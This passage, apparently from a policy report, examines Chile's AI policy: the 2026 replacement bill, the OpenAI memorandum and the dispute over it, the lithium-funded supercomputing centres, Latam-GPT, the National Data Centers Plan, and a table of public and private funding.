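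The government filed its replacement on the last day. It proposes a framework law under which nobody would need prior authorisation to develop or use AI (Olmos and Rivera, 2026, *Ministra Lincolao sobre indicación sustitutiva al proyecto de ley de IA*). Penalties would come from existing general and sector-specific laws. The government left tax incentives and the use of protected works for Congress to debate. The 2024 update had also avoided the question of protected works.

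Relying on existing law lets a bank or hospital keep the regulator it already knows, but works less well where that law has gaps. For example, the new data protection law may fill only part of the gap on redress that UNESCO had found. The replacement also focuses strongly on the state, so it could give some of Circular 711's advice legal force if Congress turns it into binding duties. The replacement departs from the comprehensive regulatory framework that the 2024 update seeks.

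### The agreement with OpenAI

Lincolao has moved faster on partnerships with companies. On 16 November 2026 she signed a memorandum with OpenAI in San Francisco to promote AI in public services and train officials, which are also aims of the 2024 update. Later agreements will settle the uses, resources and terms of access. CNN Chile's *Chile quiere jugar en las grandes ligas de la innovación global* (2026) reports Lincolao as saying that the memorandum does not provide for sharing data or buying services, and that any commercial contract would go to tender.

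Gael Yeomans, who leads the opposition party Frente Amplio, accused Lincolao of signing behind the country's back without making clear how Chileans' data would be protected. Other legislators asked why the government had chosen OpenAI. The Comptroller General's office asked the ministry for information within ten days. Lincolao answered in a letter to the newspaper *El Mercurio* that adopting AI can't mean handing over Chileans' data, and that Chile is working with several partners to build its own capabilities.

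The update promises ethical and transparency requirements in public purchasing, so a tender would be a good test of the policy. Until a tender is held, those requirements have little to apply to, but free access and training can already accustom officials to one company's products before companies compete for a contract.

The ministry that would have to manage this is also unstable, having lost two undersecretaries of science since May. Rafael Araos left that month after differences with the minister, Lincolao. His successor, Carolina Rossi, resigned after weeks of disagreement with Lincolao over the dismissal of staff, and Kast accepted her resignation on 19 November.

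## Computing capacity and public funding

Chile has the fastest internet in Latin America, according to the 2024 update published in the Diario Oficial, but few of the computers that AI developers need. The update calls this missing capacity "sovereign" computing, meaning computing under the country's own control.

To train a large language model, developers run hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs) for weeks, adjusting the model's billions of internal values, or parameters, to fit a huge body of text. Adapting a finished model to a new purpose, such as work on Chilean law, takes far fewer GPUs. Using a model to respond to users, known as inference, takes little computing per answer but continues for as long as people use the model. A university without GPUs can rent them from a foreign cloud company, but the Ministerio de Ciencia argues that the prices and terms create barriers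 for startups, universities and public bodies. Owning the machines would also let a hospital adapt a model to its patients' records without giving those records to an outside company.

Renting has advantages too. GPUs age quickly, and a small country that buys them has to pay for engineers and electricity, then for replacements a few years later.

### Two supercomputing centres

In 2022 Chile's main supercomputer for researchers was Guacolda-Leftraru, which the National Laboratory for High Performance Computing (NLHPC) runs at the University of Chile. It suits scientific simulations better than training AI models. The country had no up-to-date inventory of its other machines, and none of them appeared in the TOP500 ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers.

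On 7 November 2024, six months after the update's launch, the ministry and Corfo, the state's economic development agency, opened a competition for AI supercomputing projects. Technology companies, universities and AI transfer centres could apply, according to InvestChile's *Chile boosts artificial intelligence with supercomputing program* (2024). Each project could receive up to US$7 million and had to reserve at least 10% of its capacity for the public sector.

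The money came from lithium mining. The company SQM mines lithium in the Salar de Atacama, a salt flat in northern Chile where Corfo owns the claims. SQM's contract provides for contributions to research and development, and Corfo's *Apertura de convocatoria “Desafíos de I+D”* (2024) invited applicants to compete for them.

In April 2025 two consortia won:

- SCAI-Lab, in Santiago, brings together the University of Chile, CENIA and dozens of other institutions. It would train large models as well as run them, and expected to serve more than 700 projects in its first year.
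- CSIAA, in Viña del Mar, is a project of the internet company Tecnoera and two universities. It would mainly run models for companies and public bodies from Tecnoera's data centre, and expected more than 500 companies as early customers.

Each centre would get 7 billion pesos, according to Inria Chile (2025), the Chilean arm of a French research institute and a member of both consortia. SCAI-Lab would spend more than half of its share on hardware, and the rest would cover part of the cost of engineers and electricity, according to *U. of Chile together with 64 institutions join forces to boost AI*, from CMM, the mathematics centre that hosts the NLHPC. Member contributions and industry fees would help cover long-term costs. The consortium had to set up a new corporation before buying anything.

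Boric announced both centres in his annual address on 1 June 2025. In its handover report, written about eight months later, the ministry first says the government had started to install national infrastructure, but then admits that the projects had received no money and had not begun. The admission is more believable because it is more specific and reflects badly on the ministry. The ministry doesn't explain the delay, which may be partly due to SCAI-Lab's need for a new corporation.

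The Viña del Mar centre is now called Talasa. In *Centro de supercómputo de IA en Viña del Mar*, Olmos (2026) reported in November that it had appointed its first general manager. Olmos puts the project at US$10 million, so its partners would presumably add about US$3 million to the public award. Talasa is probably not serving customers yet, since it has only just appointed a manager. SCAI-Lab doesn't appear to be running either.

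For now, researchers depend largely on the NLHPC. Lenovo joined it as a partner in July 2026 and contributed machines with AMD processors, according to *Lenovo fortalece la supercomputación del NLHPC para impulsar la investigación científica* (MADBOXPC, 2026). In October, *Chile lidera por cuarta vez el Índice Latinoamericano de IA* (Nogales, 2026) reported that Chile has 2.1% of the region's GPUs but about 3% of its people. In November, *Poder de cómputo, la traba para desarrollar la inteligencia artificial* (Sciaraffia and Pinto, 2026) still described computing power as the obstacle to developing AI in Chile.

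In May 2026, the Kast government's science ministry linked a meeting with the chipmaker Nvidia in Silicon Valley to plans for an "AI factory" in Chile. Nvidia replied that it doesn't build such factories anywhere and has no special plans for the country, according to *Nvidia aclara que no instalará una fábrica de IA en Chile* (Ortega, 2026).

### Latam-GPT

CENIA proposed Latam-GPT in 2023 as an open language model for Latin America. Most leading models are trained mainly on English text, and CENIA wanted one that would handle the region's expressions, laws and institutions better. The Ministry of Science backed the idea and in April 2025 signed an agreement under which CAF, the regional development bank, would provide US$250,000. That probably covers only part of the cost, because the project also needed CENIA's staff and a lot of computing.

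CENIA based the design on Llama 3.3, a model from the American company Meta, and built trial versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. It collected 18 terabytes of text and processed about 4.5 trillion tokens, or word fragments, before filtering. Spanish took up 46.9% of the computing, English 28.5% and Portuguese 22.1%. There was still little material on indigenous peoples and the arts, which is a weakness in a model meant to represent the region.

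The early training ran on computers rented from Amazon Web Services. CENIA planned to move gradually to a centre at the University of Tarapacá in Arica with 96 Nvidia H200 GPUs. In December 2026, Cooperativa's *Congreso Futuro* (2026) still described a high-performance computing centre in Arica as a project yet to be installed.

The Arica centre will be small by the standards of large AI developers. By a common rule of thumb, training a 70-billion-parameter model on a single pass over 4.5 trillion tokens would take all 96 of its GPUs more than a year and a half. The centre would therefore be much more useful for adapting models or training smaller ones than for building a large model from scratch.

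The ministry scheduled the launch of Latam-GPT for 10 February 2026, a month before Boric left office. It gave no test scores in its account of the project, but advised the next government to review the model's results regularly. Comparing Latam-GPT with a general model on regional tasks, such as questions about Chilean law or Peruvian slang, would best show whether the regional text helped. The text collection may prove more valuable than the first model, because later models could also use it. More than 50 institutions in 15 countries contributed to the project, and many Chilean public bodies allowed CENIA to copy their websites.

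### The National Data Centers Plan

Commercial data centres have grown much faster than public computing. Their operating capacity rose from 35 megawatts in 2013 to 198 in 2023, and the ministry counted 30 further projects up to 2028, worth about US$4.1 billion. In August 2026, Semanario Local reported 37 operating centres and 15 more in development.

Most of the industry is around Santiago and Valparaíso, where it puts pressure on the electricity grid and water supply. In December 2024 the government published a National Data Centers Plan to guide this growth and spread it across the country. Near the end of Boric's term, its nine measures stood as follows:

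- **Siting tool.** The ministry built a digital map with more than 80 variables, including power supply, protected areas and natural hazards, to help choose locations.
- **Permit guide.** The government published it in September 2025, with the main permits, the bodies responsible and the likely waiting times.
- **Environmental criteria.** Consultants drafted the first national criteria for assessing data centres, and the environmental assessment service planned to publish them in January 2026.
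- **Clean production agreement.** The ministry and the industry association agreed on topics, including water, energy and emissions, but not yet on targets.
- **Public purchasing.** The government updated the standard terms for buying data centre services and made them compulsory for public bodies. This replaced a differently worded measure.
- **Skills.** The ministry began defining job profiles for the industry.
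- **AI campus.** The government identified a site and started a preliminary design for a regional computing centre in Antofagasta, in the north.
- **Computing for research.** Consultants from the Inter-American Development Bank were studying this as part of the campus.
- **Oversight committee.** Ministries, local governments, companies, universities and civil society groups began meeting in 2025.

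The government made the most progress on documents and tools that help private investors. The campus and the research capacity, the two measures that would have given researchers computing power, were still at the design stage.

The dispute over water and energy shaped the plan from the start. At public sessions in May and October 2024, neighbourhood groups and environmental organisations raised concerns about how much water and electricity data centres use, and how little the public knows about it. Companies complained that they needed many permits and waited too long for them. The ministry pointed to Ireland and the Netherlands, where fast growth without planning had overloaded the grid and turned communities against the industry. The plan therefore encourages efficient cooling and careful water use.

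The new environmental criteria help only if a project goes through an assessment. Puranoticia's *Puchuncaví entra al mapa de los data centers* (2026) reported in November that the Argentine group Flexen Global had asked the authorities whether its planned data centre needed one. The project includes an electricity substation and 48 backup diesel generators. The generators should run mainly during power cuts and tests, but there are enough of them to make the need for an assessment a serious question.

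More data centres don't necessarily give Chilean researchers more computing capacity. Megawatts measure how much electricity the equipment can draw, and much of that equipment stores files or runs banking systems. Amazon has announced three data centres in Chile, according to Puranoticia's *Experto analiza el impacto de la inteligencia artificial en Chile* (2026). Researchers may be able to rent computing there, as Latam-GPT did from Amazon's cloud, but Amazon will set the price and choose the hardware. A publicly funded centre can reserve time for work that matters to the country but earns no revenue.

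### Who paid, and what the update caused

The 2024 decree sets no overall budget, so the figures here come from separate projects. Two items in the table have no direct connection to the update. According to an undated CMM account, ANID had put 5.1 billion pesos into the NLHPC's programme, which began in 2009. Corfo chose four programmes to promote AI in the health and food industries, with more than 20 billion pesos of public and private money, according to the UC School of Engineering, which takes part in one of them.

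| Item | Pesos | US dollars | Source of money | Year | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLHPC | 5.1 billion | About 5 million | ANID | From 2009 | Spent |
| 2021 action plan | 26 billion over ten years | 32 million | Public funds | 2021 | Announced |
| SCAI-Lab | 7 billion | 7 million | Lithium contract, through Corfo | 2025 | Awarded; unpaid in early 2026 |
| CSIAA (Talasa) | 7 billion | 7 million | Lithium contract, through Corfo | 2025 | Awarded; unpaid in early 2026 |
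| Latam-GPT | About 250 million | 250,000 | CAF | 2025 | Awarded, in instalments |
| Four AI programmes for industry | Over 20 billion | Over 20 million | Corfo and private partners | Undated | Awarded |
| Private data centres | About 4,100 billion | 4.1 billion | Companies | Up to 2028 | US$2.9 billion under way, the rest at an early stage |

When a source gives only one currency, the other amount is calculated at 1,000 pesos to the dollar, the rate implied by the two Corfo awards. The rows overlap in purpose and cover different periods, so their total is not the policy's budget.

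The table leaves out CENIA's core funding and ANID's doctoral scholarships in AI, for which the gazette gives no amounts. Both began before the update. The table also leaves out a supercomputing network between Europe and Latin America, launched in October 2025, in which the NLHPC and CENIA represent Chile. CMM notes that this network has its own funding.

Chile's two supercomputing awards are small even for a region that spends little. *Índice Latinoamericano de Inteligencia Artificial 2025* (Soto, Durán and colleagues, 2026) reports that Latin America and the Caribbean produce 6.6% of the world's GDP but receive 1.12% of its AI investment. It puts recent public investment in data centres across the region at almost US$200 million, compared with more than US$8 billion in private investment announced for the next ten years. The two Chilean awards equal about 7% of the public total.

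Most of the projects would probably have gone ahead without the update. CENIA had proposed Latam-GPT before the government finished revising the policy, and the money came from CAF. The four Corfo programmes belong to the economy ministry's plan for productive development. The data centres plan came from the government's cabinet for growth and employment, which the science ministry joined in December 2023. The ministry links the data centres plan to the AI action plan through only one measure, on connectivity.

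The supercomputing competition has the strongest link to the update. The same ministry opened it six months after the launch, to fill a gap that the policy describes. But the money came from the lithium contract, and CENIA, in its index, and UNESCO had already argued for more computing. The update may have contributed to Corfo's decision to spend 14 billion pesos of lithium money on AI rather than on another field of research. That amount is about half of what the 2021 action plan had promised over ten years, although neither centre had received any of it by early 2026.
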